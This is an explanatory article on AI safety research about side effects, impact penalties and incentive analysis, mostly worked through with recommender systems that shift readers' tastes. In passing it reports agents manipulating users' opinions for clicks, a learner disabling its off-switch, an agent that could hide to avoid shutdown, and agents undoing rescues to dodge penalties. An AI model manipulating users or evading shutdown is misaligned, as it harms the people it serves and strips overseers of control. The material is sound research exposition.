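# Stability of AI systems: the problem of harm an agent has no incentive to cause

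## What it means for an AI system to be stable

A content recommender is a program that picks which articles, videos or posts each person sees. Its developers can judge it by how well it predicts clicks. Suppose all it does is predict a reader's favorite topic from their past clicks and put an article on that topic at the top of the page. If people grow more interested in whatever they see often, a reader with a mild taste for crime stories will have a strong one after some months of good predictions. The program is not rewarded for this change, because its score on each article depends only on whether the reader clicks that article.

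A familiar worry in AI safety, the study of how AI systems do harm and how to prevent it, is that an agent (a system that chooses actions) will do damage because the damage raises its score. In the crime reader's case, however, the agent had no incentive to influence the thing it changed. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls a part of the world stable when actions that do not aim to influence it are unlikely to harm it, and unstable when such actions can easily harm it.

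Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, had already pointed out that a recommender can raise its accuracy either by making better predictions or by making its audience easier to predict, for instance by driving away less predictable readers. They regard changing the audience as cheating in the case of news, and a designer can try to set up the training so that it doesn't reward this. Even if that works, the crime reader's drift continues, because accurate prediction is enough to cause it. Farquhar and colleagues found this in a simulated recommender, where the drift slowed but continued after they removed the incentive to change preferences.

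### Delicate states

The definitions use the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from reward. The state of the world at any moment is everything about the situation that affects what happens next. The agent takes an action, the state changes, and the agent receives a reward, a number its designers chose to represent success. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions based on what it observes. The goal of training is to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible on average.

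Farquhar and colleagues split the state into a robust part, *s*, and a delicate part, *z*. The next state and the reward can depend on both. In their recommender, readers' preferences are delicate and their loyalty to the platform is robust. They reason that a platform may fairly win loyalty through good service but should not try to influence anyone's tastes.

A state is delicate when it is both subtle and manipulable. A state is subtle when it is hard to specify a reward for, which can happen for several reasons. There may be no accepted ranking of its possible values, as with political views, or it may be wrong to write a ranking into a machine. A ranking may exist that nobody trusts the designers to describe. Sometimes the designers can describe the ranking but cannot enforce it. For example, if the delicate state is the software that computes the agent's reward, an agent that alters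 the software may also have removed the penalty for altering it. The law may also rule out a reward, since a trading agent rewarded for moving an asset's price may be committing market manipulation. Finally, designers may decline to reward something to keep roles separate, much as judges may have to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences.

Leaving the delicate state out of the reward does not solve the problem. A reward that counts clicks has no term for a reader's tastes, but tastes determine what the reader clicks, so an agent that optimises over many steps can get more reward by changing them. The second property of a delicate state is that it is manipulable, meaning that actions that aim to influence it can easily harm it. A person's political beliefs might be both subtle and manipulable, because it is hard to say which beliefs a machine should promote, and an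 agent that tries to change them could do a lot of damage.

Farquhar and colleagues propose removing the agent's incentive to control *z* rather than specifying a reward for it. They do this with a path-specific objective, a training goal that counts only the effects of an action on reward that do not pass through *z*, the delicate state. This makes the agent safe only if *z* is also stable. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) restates the scheme in the same terms.

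### Accident and intent

Something can be both manipulable and stable, like a puzzle box. It comes apart easily when someone presses the right spots in the right way, but stays shut when they fumble with it at random or use it as a mallet. A house of cards is manipulable but unstable, because a draught can knock it down as easily as a finger can.

Farquhar and colleagues compare the distinction between stable and non-manipulable systems to the one cyber-security draws between safety and security. A system is secure, or not manipulable, if it withstands malicious actors. In this narrow sense, it is safe, or stable, if it withstands natural behaviour, which is behaviour an agent might show without any incentive to influence the delicate state, such as accurate prediction or random choice. For example, a code-hosting website might make users type "Delete my_repo" before it erases a project.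 This makes the project safer because hardly anyone types that by accident, but no more secure because anyone who wants to delete the project can still type the words. A secret password improves both safety and security because it prevents accidental deletion and keeps out hostile strangers.

Removing an agent's incentive to cause harm is like making sure that nobody wants to delete a project. If deleting it requires typing a confirmation phrase, that is enough to protect the project. Without that requirement, one slip can still erase everything. The approach therefore suits settings that are safe but not secure, and offers much less in settings that are neither.

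An agent with no incentive to influence a delicate state is indifferent to it, so it has no incentive to protect it either. If two articles are equally likely to draw a click and one would leave the reader worse off, nothing in the agent's objective favours the harmless one. Krueger and colleagues note that removing an incentive for a behaviour does not prohibit the behaviour, which may still occur incidentally. They still often prefer indifference, because an agent with an incentive to preserve people's preferences would have reason to keep good arguments and new evidence from them, preventing changes that should be allowed. Whether an indifferent agent does harm depends on how the delicate state, *z*, responds to things the agent does for other reasons, and "stable" describes that response.

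### Incentives on a diagram

Whether an agent has an incentive to influence something depends on what causes what. Researchers draw these causal relationships as a causal influence diagram, a graph in which the agent's decisions and goals have their own kinds of node. *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, uses squares for decisions, diamonds for goals (the reward, also called utility), and nodes with rounded edges for chance variables, which cover everything else in the environment. An arrow means that one thing influences another, except that an arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it chooses. In the paper's simplest example, today's state and the action together determine tomorrow's state, which determines the reward. An arrow also runs from today's state to the action because the agent sees that state before it acts.

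Missing arrows matter as much as drawn ones. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses the diagrams to study whether training can make an AI system honest. In one example, the developers of a weather reporter have readings of temperature, rainfall and wind but not sunshine. They cannot check its answers about sunshine against the truth, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward.

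The crime reader fits on a diagram of about the same size. The square is the choice of article. There are two chance nodes, the reader's tastes today and the reader's tastes next month, and the diamond is today's click. Today's tastes and the article determine the click, and the article also nudges next month's tastes. Now add a diamond for next month's click, with an arrow into it from next month's tastes. A path runs from the article through the reader's tastes to a reward. That path is the graphical sign of an incentive: according to Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, an agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if the variable lies on a directed path from its decision to its goal. (*Agent Incentives* (2021) gives the exact definition, under the name "instrumental control incentive".)

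When the extra diamond is removed again, the path stops at the reader's tastes and the incentive disappears, but the arrow from the article to the tastes remains. That arrow now represents unmotivated influence, an effect of the agent's actions on something it has no incentive to control.

The diagram shows only that the arrow exists. How strongly tastes respond to an article, and whether the response does harm, depend on the equations behind the nodes. Two recommenders with identical diagrams can therefore differ in whether their readers' tastes are stable.

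### What "deliberate" means

Farquhar and colleagues also write of intention, and of deliberate and non-deliberate actions, in a narrow, non-psychological sense. An agent influences a state deliberately if it has an incentive over that state and does influence it. The idea follows the philosophical work of Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, who proposed formal definitions of intention and blameworthiness in 2018. Everitt and colleagues describe a version of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test, which checks whether the agent would have acted differently if its decision had no effect on the variable.

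None of this refers to consciousness, or to the agent's type of model or learning algorithm. Even a very simple recommender can manipulate its readers deliberately in this sense, and a system far cleverer than its readers can change them without doing so deliberately. Krueger and colleagues point out that an incentive can be present, in that some behaviour would raise the score, while the learner never pursues it because of limited capacity, too little data or chance, so its behaviour may not reveal the incentive. The label "unmotivated" is therefore based on an analysis of the objective and the environment, and watching the agent for a while is a poor substitute.

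### What stability is a property of

Stability is primarily a property of a part of the world, relative to some range of behaviours. A reader's tastes might hold up under three recommendations a day from a mediocre predictor but change under three hundred from an excellent one. An agent is stable only in a derived sense, when its policy keeps to behaviours that the delicate states around it can withstand. If its developers replace it with a more capable agent, a stable state may become unstable even though the state itself has not changed. Stability is also a matter of likelihood, since someone who fumbles with a puzzle box for long enough may open it by luck.

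"Stable" has at least four other meanings in writing about AI. In control theory, a system is stable if it stays near an equilibrium, or returns to it, after a disturbance. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) applies this sense to AI safety, defining stability as the tendency to return to a desired set of states after a perturbation. In learning theory, an algorithm is stable if small changes to its training data, such as leaving out one of a thousand handwritten letters, barely change its predictions. People who worry about AI systems that keep learning after release use "stability" to mean that a system's goals persist. Finally, an alignment mechanism is reflectively stable if it survives the AI's own reflection, meaning that the AI would not disable it when given the option. A recommender could be stable in all four senses and still change its readers' tastes.

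Which parts of the world are stable in Farquhar and colleagues' sense is largely an empirical question. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically and independently while influences pull them in many directions. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned active American users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished the study. Among users who had started on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved an index of their views on policy and current political news by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. It had no detectable effect on their party identification or on the gap between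 their feelings towards the two parties. Switching the algorithm off for people who already used it did not move their views back, and the researchers think this is partly because users kept following the activist accounts they had found through it.

So party loyalty held steady over the seven weeks, while opinions on particular issues shifted slightly. But the experiment compared feeds and did not determine what X's algorithm was optimising, so it cannot show that the influence was unmotivated. It is also hard to judge whether the shift was harmful, which is part of what makes political beliefs subtle.

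Shorter exposure seems to have less effect. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* describes how researchers built a YouTube-like site, filled it with real videos on two policy issues, and gave people either slanted or balanced recommendations. They surveyed participants about a week before they used the site and immediately after, and found only limited effects on polarisation. This is mildly reassuring about a single session, but a survey taken right afterwards would hardly detect a change that builds up over months of ordinary use, as the crime reader's did.

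## Penalising side effects or removing the incentive, 2016 to 2020

A recommender that changes its readers' tastes while it predicts their clicks is one case of a general problem that AI safety researchers call negative side effects. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates it with a robot that has to move a box across a room where a vase of water stands in the way. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over because going round takes longer, even though it gains nothing from breaking it. Amodei and colleagues point out that designers who reward one aspect of the environment implicitly express indifference to everything else, so the agent may cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage at its task.

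Designers could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every such accident in advance. Amodei and colleagues therefore looked for general remedies, and two of their suggestions grew into separate lines of research. One is an impact regulariser, which penalises changes to the environment whatever the agent's reason for making them. The other, variable indifference, comes from their discussion of agents that game their reward. It means getting an agent to optimise some variables without trying to optimise others, so that it might maximise its reward without trying to manipulate the people around it.

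Penalising change in general makes sense only if most changes are bad. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be harmful on average because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. This assumption is fair for a furnished office but weaker for a person's tastes, which people expect, and often want, to change.

### Attainable utility preservation

Penalising an agent for changing the world requires a way to measure change. Counting the features of the world that differ is unreliable, because the count depends on how the designer describes the world. For example, a spinning fan counts as unchanged if the description includes only that the fan is on, but as constantly changing if it includes the angle of the blades.

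Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measured change by what the agent could still achieve afterwards. Their example is a factory robot with a faulty reward. If the robot goes to the wrong place, the designers can still correct the reward, but if it wrecks an expensive machine, the correction comes too late. Many possible goals depend on that machine, probably including the one the designers should have specified. So a robot that keeps its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will tend to keep its ability to pursue the right one, even if nobody has specified it.

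In attainable utility preservation, the designers supply a set of auxiliary reward functions *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on alongside the task reward *R*, and use them only for measurement. For each one, the agent learns *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*), the most reward it could collect under *R*ᵢ from then on if it took action *a* in state *s*, with later rewards counting for less. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing.

Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

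Scale(*s*) = Σᵢ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)

New reward(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Penalty(*s*, *a*) / Scale(*s*)

The penalty adds up how much the action changes the agent's prospects on each auxiliary goal, compared with doing nothing. Dividing by the scale turns this into a share of the agent's total prospects, and λ sets how heavily to penalise that share. Turner and colleagues suggest reading λ, loosely, as the designers' view of how badly they may have misspecified *R*.

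Suppose the box-moving robot has three auxiliary goals, and that if it does nothing for a moment it could still collect 10, 6 and 4 from them. The scale is the sum of these, 20. Smashing through the vase cuts the second goal, which involves the vase, from 6 to 1 and leaves the other two unchanged. The penalty is 5, a quarter of the scale. With λ at 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments, this takes 0.67 × 0.25, or about 0.17, off the robot's reward. If the time saved is worth 0.1 of task reward, the shortcut leaves the robot about 0.07 worse off. Going round the vase changes the three values only slightly, say to 10, 5.9 and 4.1, and takes off less than 0.01, so the robot goes round. With λ at 0.2, the shortcut would take off only 0.05, less than the 0.1 gained, and the robot would break the vase.

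In that example, the third prospect rose from 4 to 4.1, and the penalty counted that rise as well. Turner and colleagues penalise gains on purpose. Suppose the designers are about to switch the robot off, so that doing nothing means being off. A robot that hides in the factory has better prospects on every goal than one that is off, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding.

The experimenters tested the method on five gridworlds, small boards where an agent moves one square at a time. Each board allowed a side effect that the reward did not cover: pushing a crate permanently into a corner, bumping into a pacing person, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on its conveyor belt, or stopping a pallet on its way to a person. The agent earned 1 for its task, and the experimenters recorded a hidden penalty of 2 for the side effect. An ordinary learner with no penalty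 caused three of the five side effects. An agent with the full method avoided all of them, although its auxiliary rewards were drawn at random. The experimenters used 30 auxiliary rewards by default, but as few as five were enough. They take this as evidence that an agent's prospects on different goals tend to rise and fall together.

That agent had a perfect model of its board and could plan nine steps ahead, whereas a version that learned without a model disabled the off-switch. It's also unclear how far the result carries over to people. On a tiny board, almost any random goal depends on whether a crate is stuck in a corner. But a recommender's ability to achieve random goals might barely change as a reader's taste for crime stories grows, and then the penalty for causing that drift would be very small.

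### Choosing a baseline

Turner and colleagues compared each action with doing nothing at that moment. Other comparisons are possible, and each creates its own bad incentives. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) separated the measure of change from the baseline and tested the combinations. The baseline is the assumed default course of events with which an agent's actual effects are compared.

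The simplest baseline is the starting state. Amodei and colleagues had already warned that an agent with this baseline would resist every source of change, including other people. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated this on a board representing a restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the agent can no longer return to the starting state. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 on a scale where 1 is ideal and 0 means taking the customer's food away. When the researchers added a penalty on lost options with the starting state as baseline, the score fell to 0, because the agent took the dish off the belt to preserve that state. A recommender that used its readers' tastes at sign-up as the baseline would have a similar reason to keep a teenager's tastes from changing with age.

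The inaction baseline compares the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent leaves it alone. In another example, a vase on the belt is about to fall off and break, and the agent is rewarded for removing it. The vase would have broken without the agent, so after the rescue the agent is penalised for every moment the vase stays whole. It therefore collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. Several of their penalties produced it when used with the inaction baseline, as did a version of Turner and colleagues' method.

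Turner and colleagues chose stepwise inaction, which compares acting with not acting at each step, starting from the agent's current state. The agent is penalised once for rescuing the vase, when it earns the reward, and has no reason to undo the rescue. However, the comparison can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase has not broken by the next step, and when it does break, the baseline already includes the fall.

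The off-switch example shows how large the error can be. If an auxiliary reward gives 1 for every step on which the agent is still running, with a discount factor of 0.996 per step, disabling the switch now gives a discounted total of 1 / (1 − 0.996), or 250. Doing nothing now gives 249, because the agent can still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty for escaping shutdown is therefore 1, whereas a comparison with actually being off would make it 250. The usual repair is a rollout, in which the agent simulates taking the action and then doing nothing for a while, and compares the result with doing nothing throughout.

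Adding rollouts to a stepwise penalty can leave an agent with no incentive to prevent harm it has set in motion. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of an agent that must open the front door to go shopping, letting in wind that will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. A stepwise penalty with rollouts penalises the agent for the predicted breakage as soon as it opens the door, and closing the door does not cancel that penalty. The inaction baseline would give the agent a reason to close the door, but also a reason to put rescued vases back on conveyor belts. Lindner and colleagues conclude that neither baseline allows helpful undoing while preventing the harmful kind. They propose using a causal graph to distinguish the two, so that the agent may undo the effects of steps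 it took to reach its goal but not the consequences of the goal itself. Their proposal covers only tasks with a distinct goal state, and they leave the general case open.

The baselines that rely on inaction also assume that doing nothing is safe. A robot that suddenly stops acting while carrying a heavy box will drop it. Doing nothing while driving on a winding road leads to a crash, which would spill any coffee in the car anyway, so, as Krakovna and colleagues note, a driving agent with a stepwise baseline is not penalised for spilling it. For a recommender, it isn't clear what doing nothing would be. It could mean showing an empty page, posts in order of time, or posts chosen at random, and the measured effect on a reader's tastes would differ for each.

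### Deciding which changes count

A penalty proportional to the size of a change treats good and bad changes alike. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for every kilogram of waste. It will choose the reaction with the least waste, even if that waste is toxic and another reaction would produce slightly more waste that is harmless. If the system found a free way to capture carbon dioxide alongside its work, the penalty would discourage that too.

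Designers can correct for this by choosing auxiliary goals that reflect what they value. But then they have to correctly specify which side effects are good and which are bad in every situation, a task that a general penalty was supposed to spare them. This is harder for a delicate state such as a reader's political views, because a designer who can't say which views a reader should hold also can't say which changes in those views should go unpenalised.

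The size of the penalty weight λ matters as much as the choice of side-effect measure. Krakovna and colleagues contrast a robot that has a vase in its path with one that has to make an omelette. The penalty should stop the first from breaking the vase without stopping the second from breaking eggs, though both are irreversible. λ must therefore be high enough to outweigh the time saved by walking through the vase, but low enough that making the omelette is still worthwhile. In Turner and colleagues' grids, reaching the goal ended the episode and reduced the agent's prospects on every auxiliary goal to zero. The penalty before weighting then equalled the full scale, so finishing the task earned 1 − λ. That was 0.33 at the default λ, and the agent never finished when λ was above 1.

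Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues object that the useful range may be so narrow that a designer lowering λ goes straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does damage. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces hand-tuning with conformal methods, statistical procedures that adjust λ as undesirable outcomes come in and guarantee a limit on their long-run rate. This helps when someone can recognise an undesirable outcome after the fact, which is again hard when the outcome is a change in a reader's opinions.

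The penalty also causes problems in environments where small causes have large effects. Acting and not acting lead to quite different futures there, so nearly every action is heavily penalised. Lindner and colleagues expect the agent to do nothing unless λ is very small, and when λ is that small the penalty no longer prevents real harm. The problem gets worse as the agent gets better at prediction, because it foresees more of the consequences of its actions and is penalised for all of them.

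### Removing the motive

Variable indifference avoids most of these choices. The designer does not need a baseline course of events or a penalty for change, and only has to make sure that influencing the variable does not help the agent. This requires being able to tell when it would help.

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, started by asking whether an agent would get more reward if it could set a given variable in its environment to anything it liked. If so, they said the agent had an intervention incentive on that variable. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, found this definition too broad. Under it, a chess program would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, although it has no way to bring that about.

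They narrowed the idea with the example of a lecturer who wants good test results and has to decide whether to put a lecture online. Fewer ill students would improve the results, but the lecturer has no influence over illness. The decision does affect attendance, which in turn affects the results. It also affects them in other ways, since students can replay an online lecture. Attendance is a means by which the decision affects the results if the average result would differ when the lecture goes ahead as the lecturer chose but students turn up as if the lecturer had chosen the opposite. This test isolates the effect that comes through attendance.

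An agent has an incentive to control a variable if the reward would be different had only that variable responded to a different action. Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain this by imagining two copies of the agent's decision, one that affects the world only through the variable and one that affects it in every other way. The agent has the incentive if changing the first copy changes the reward. Researchers now call this an instrumental control incentive, the name that *Agent Incentives* gave it when it merged the work of 2019 and 2020.

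The definition covers an agent that makes a single decision, which may be the choice of a whole policy. Let *X* be the variable, *U* the agent's total reward, and *c* whatever the agent observes before it decides. Write *X*(*d*) for the value *X* would have taken under decision *d*, and *U*(*X*(*d*)) for the reward if *X* took that value while everything else followed from the agent's actual decision. There is an instrumental control incentive on *X* in situation *c* if, for every optimal policy, some alternative decision *d* makes the two averages differ:

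E[*U*(*X*(*d*)) | *c*] ≠ E[*U* | *c*]

The definition requires this of every optimal policy because, if even one did not use *X*, the agent could perform optimally without it. Carey, Langlois and colleagues explicitly state "some alternative decision", which the formula in *Agent Incentives* leaves implicit.

A designer rarely has the numbers to compute these averages, but a causal influence diagram is often enough. *Agent Incentives* proves that a single-decision diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on *X* if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision to *X* and on to a reward. If no path leads from the decision to *X*, a different decision leaves *X* unchanged, so *U*(*X*(*d*)) equals *U*. If no path leads from *X* to a reward, *X* may change but the reward does not, so the two are again equal. Conversely, the paper shows how to choose the functions behind any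 diagram with such a path so that the incentive appears.

If the diagram has no path, there is no incentive, whatever the numbers behind it, but a path shows only that an incentive is possible. With particular numbers, the incentive may be tiny or absent.

### Posts, opinions and clicks

*Agent Incentives* applies the test to a recommender that chooses posts to get clicks. The designers want it to suit each user's interests, but not to show polarising posts to get more clicks. In the diagram, the recommender sees a model of the user's original opinions before choosing the posts. The posts and the original opinions produce the user's influenced opinions, and the posts and the influenced opinions determine the clicks, which are the reward.

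The influenced opinions and the clicks both lie on a path from the choice of posts to the reward. The original opinions affect the clicks but do not lie on such a path, because the recommender's choice cannot change them. So the recommender may have an incentive to influence opinions, perhaps by stirring up strong emotions, since an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict.

An example with invented numbers shows how the definition works. A recommender must show either a hundred political posts or a hundred apolitical ones to a user with mild opinions. Apolitical posts leave the opinions mild and get 45 clicks. Political posts harden them and get 60, so the recommender shows political posts. The nested question is how many clicks the political posts would get if the user's opinions responded as if the posts had been apolitical. The opinions would then stay mild, and in this example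 a user with mild opinions clicks on 40 of the political posts, fewer than the 45 clicks from apolitical ones. Because 40 differs from the actual 60, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions.

The proposed redesign rewards the recommender for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions, instead of the clicks it gets. This removes the arrow from influenced opinions to reward, and so the only path that ran through those opinions. A path still runs from the posts to the predicted clicks, so the recommender still has a reason to offer posts the user would like. With the invented numbers, the model predicts 40 clicks for political posts and 45 for apolitical ones, so the recommender shows the apolitical posts.

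The redesign depends on a model that predicts what the original user would click, without building in the effect of earlier posts on the user's opinions. *Agent Incentives* suggests training this model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw that post alone. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe a case where a similar arrangement goes wrong. In an actor-critic system, the actor chooses actions to get a good score from the critic, which learns to predict the real reward. On the diagram, the actor has no incentive to control the state of the world, because its score comes directly from the critic. It still behaves as if it had one, because the critic keeps learning which actions lead to rewarding states. By the same reasoning, if developers kept retraining the click model on users whom the recommender had already changed, the redesigned recommender could start to act as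 if it had an incentive to change them.

### What made incentives attractive

The path test needs no access to the agent's internal workings. Carey, Langlois and colleagues compare it to predicting that a chess player will try to capture the queen, or that a pilot will climb to a safe altitude. These predictions assume only that the agent is competent enough to do what serves its goal. A designer can therefore use the test to compare two reward schemes before building the system.

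The test also needs less information about the world than an impact measure does. Ward, Everitt and colleagues note in *Reward hacking from a causal perspective* that penalising a recommender for its impact on users' preferences requires a causal model of how possible recommendations would affect those preferences. Micah Carroll and colleagues inferred such a model from recorded interactions, but in a toy environment. The path test needs only the arrows in the causal diagram. Designers often know many of these already, because they chose, for example, what the agent observes and what earns it reward. The test also suits subtle states particularly well, because nobody has to decide which opinions are good.

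The test gives only a yes-or-no answer, so it cannot show which of two incentives is stronger. A missing arrow in the diagram can also hide an incentive. Diagrams are poorly suited to worlds whose causal connections change over time, as they might between a recommender and its users over several years.

### The accidents that the test leaves out

*Agent Incentives* also states that the definition of an instrumental control incentive does not consider side effects of the optimal policy. Even if every optimal policy affects a variable in the same way, there is no instrumental control incentive on that variable if it leads to no reward.

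This happens in the recommender example if the user would click on only 35 out of a hundred apolitical posts and everything else is as before. The redesigned recommender predicts 40 clicks for politics and 35 for the rest, so it shows politics. The user's opinions harden just as they did under the original design, even though the recommender now has no incentive to harden them, and the diagram correctly shows none. Later researchers defined a broader concept, the impact incentive, to include such cases.

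A penalty can prevent this accident. If the recommender's penalty for hardening the user's opinions were equivalent to ten clicks, political posts would be worth 30 and apolitical posts 35. The recommender would have to foresee the hardening, but the penalty would work whether or not the recommender had any reason to cause it.

But the penalty also applies to changes the user would welcome. Suppose a post about astronomy would give the same user a lasting new interest. If that moves the user as far from the baseline as the political posts do, the recommender receives the same ten-click penalty and has reason to leave the post out. Ward and colleagues make this objection to impact measures and use the path test to make another. Because the penalty depends on the user's preferences, the diagram now has a path from the posts through the preferences to the reward. The penalised recommender therefore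 has an instrumental control incentive on the preferences, and may act deliberately to keep them at the baseline.

Ward and colleagues distinguish an agent that tries not to influence people, because of an impact penalty, from one that doesn't try to influence them, because it has no incentive to. The second agent leaves people free to develop new interests, including ones it happens to encourage. It also allows feedback loops, such as an echo chamber in which each accurate recommendation narrows what the reader wants next. Ward and colleagues suggest combining incentive removal with other techniques to deal with such loops, but warn that adding an impact measure would bring back some of the bad incentives the designer had removed.

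## How an agent can influence what it has no incentive to influence, 2021

In the last example, the redesigned recommender hardened a user's opinions because the posts it preferred for other reasons happened to have that effect. Its click model was correct, but in *Counterfactual control incentives*, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman (2021) considered an agent that has to learn such a model from data. They argued that it can end up making the same choices as a manipulative agent, even though the diagram shows no incentive to manipulate.

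Armstrong and Gorman give the example of a mobile game that makes money by selling weapons. The agent picks an opponent for each new player, and its reward is the amount the player then spends. One tactic is to match the newcomer with a better player who carries an expensive weapon. The newcomer loses, concludes that the weapon decided the match, and buys it. Armstrong and Gorman cite a patent for this tactic.

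The player's ranking of the weapons is *R*₀ before the match and *R* after it. A path runs from the choice of opponent through *R* to the payment, so the agent can have an instrumental control incentive on the ranking. To remove this incentive, the designers use the redesign that Carey and colleagues proposed for recommenders, and reward the agent for the payment it predicts from *R*₀. The new objective is what the player would have paid if the original ranking had replaced the new one, "everything else being equal".

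### What "everything else" includes

Armstrong and Gorman compare that phrase to a partial derivative, the rate at which a quantity changes when one input changes and the others stay fixed. The rate is undefined until someone specifies what stays fixed. For example, as a rectangle gets wider, its area grows faster if its height stays fixed than if its perimeter does.

The match changes the player's ranking and also teaches the player something about the game. Armstrong and Gorman add this knowledge to the diagram as *K* and suppose that only *K* and *R* affect what the player pays. The objective then becomes the payment that would follow if *R*₀ replaced *R* while *K* stayed as the match left it.

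In the first version, the game sells a wooden spoon, a longsword and the Flaming Poisoning Raging Sword of Doom. The spoon is inferior, and the two swords work equally well, which the player knows at the start. The flaming sword costs more and has more lights and sound effects. The agent can choose a strong opponent with a longsword or an equally strong one with the flaming sword. Either way the player learns that swords are useful, so *K* is the same. But facing the flaming sword makes the player overrate it, while facing the longsword doesn't change the player's ranking of the weapons.

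Suppose the longsword costs 5 dollars and the flaming sword 20 (these prices are invented). The original agent compares 5 with 20 and chooses the opponent with the flaming sword. The redesigned agent predicts how much a player would pay if they had learned that swords are useful but still had the original ranking. Every player who faced a longsword fits that description, and they all paid 5 dollars. So the agent predicts 5 dollars for either opponent and has no reason to prefer the one with the flaming sword.

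Because the agent is indifferent, it also has no reason to avoid the flaming sword. Armstrong and Gorman concede in a footnote that such redesigns often still allow bad policies and remove only part of the incentive towards them.

### The mace

In the second version, the expensive weapon is the Flaming Poisoning Raging Mace of Doom. It is again exactly as good as the longsword, but players handle it differently. Players who lose start to learn the weapon their opponent used, so the choice of opponent changes *K* and *R* together.

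The redesigned agent has to predict how much a player with mace skills but the original ranking would pay. Its data include no such player, because every match against a mace changes both skills and ranking. The agent therefore has to extrapolate, and at least two models fit its data. A ranking model predicts that players pay 20 dollars if they rank the mace first and 5 otherwise, while a knowledge model predicts that they pay 20 if they have mace skills and 5 otherwise.

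| Situation | Knowledge (*K*) | Ranking (*R*) | Players pay | Ranking model | Knowledge model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent has a longsword | sword skills | original | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Opponent has a mace | mace skills | mace first | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Opponent has a mace, original ranking put back | mace skills | original | never observed | 5 | 20 |

If the agent has learned the ranking model, the redesign works as it did with the swords. If it has learned the knowledge model, it predicts 20 dollars for the mace and 5 for the longsword, and sends newcomers against the mace as before. Restoring the original ranking changes nothing, because the knowledge model does not use the ranking.

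This can happen even when the agent gives some weight to the ranking. Suppose it gives a weight *w*, between 0 and 1, to the ranking and 1 − *w* to the knowledge. Every value of *w* fits the observed rows perfectly, and the agent predicts 5 + 15 × (1 − *w*) dollars for the unobserved row. With equal weights, the prediction is $12.50, well above $5. The agent is indifferent only when *w* is 1, and some standard fitting methods split the weight evenly between two inputs that always move together.

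Machine-learning researchers meet the same ambiguity elsewhere. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) describes AI systems that settle on the simplest goal compatible with their training data, even when the designers intended another. In the platform game CoinRun, the coin is at the right-hand end of every training level, so an agent can learn to run right without learning to seek the coin. Armstrong and his colleagues' algorithm could extend the goal correctly to new levels, which shows that additional methods can sometimes resolve the ambiguity, though they demonstrated this only on a simplified problem.

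The knowledge model may also be true. A player who has begun to learn the mace might buy one while thinking it no better than a longsword. The agent's prediction is then right, and it chooses the mace for its effect on *K*, which the designers left it an incentive to influence. The player's ranking still changes, as a side effect of the agent's teaching. Better data would rule out the knowledge model only if it were false.

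### Mutual information

What separates the mace from the sword is that *K* and *R* carry information about each other. Mutual information measures how much observing one variable tells an observer about another. Let *p*(*k*, *r*) be the share of players who end up with knowledge *k* and ranking *r* together, and let *p*(*k*) and *p*(*r*) be the shares for each separately. Then

I(*K*; *R*) = Σ *p*(*k*, *r*) × log₂ [*p*(*k*, *r*) / (*p*(*k*) × *p*(*r*))]

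The sum runs over the combinations that occur, and the result is in bits. Suppose the agent tries both opponents equally often during training. With the swords, every player has the same *K*, so *p*(*k*) is 1, every fraction equals 1, every logarithm is 0 and the mutual information is 0. With the mace, half the players have sword skills and the original ranking, and half have mace skills and the new one. Each fraction is ½ divided by ¼, or 2, whose logarithm is 1, so the mutual information is 1 bit. Since 1 bit is all the information there is in a ranking with two equally common values, an observer who knows what such a player has learned also knows the player's ranking.

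Armstrong and Gorman argue that mutual information of this kind will generally undermine the redesign. Even with no data on rankings, the agent will find that matches against a mace lead to mace skills and high payments. Giving it the rankings, and telling it to put back the original one, may weaken this association. Someone could construct a case where it disappears, but there is no general reason to expect that.

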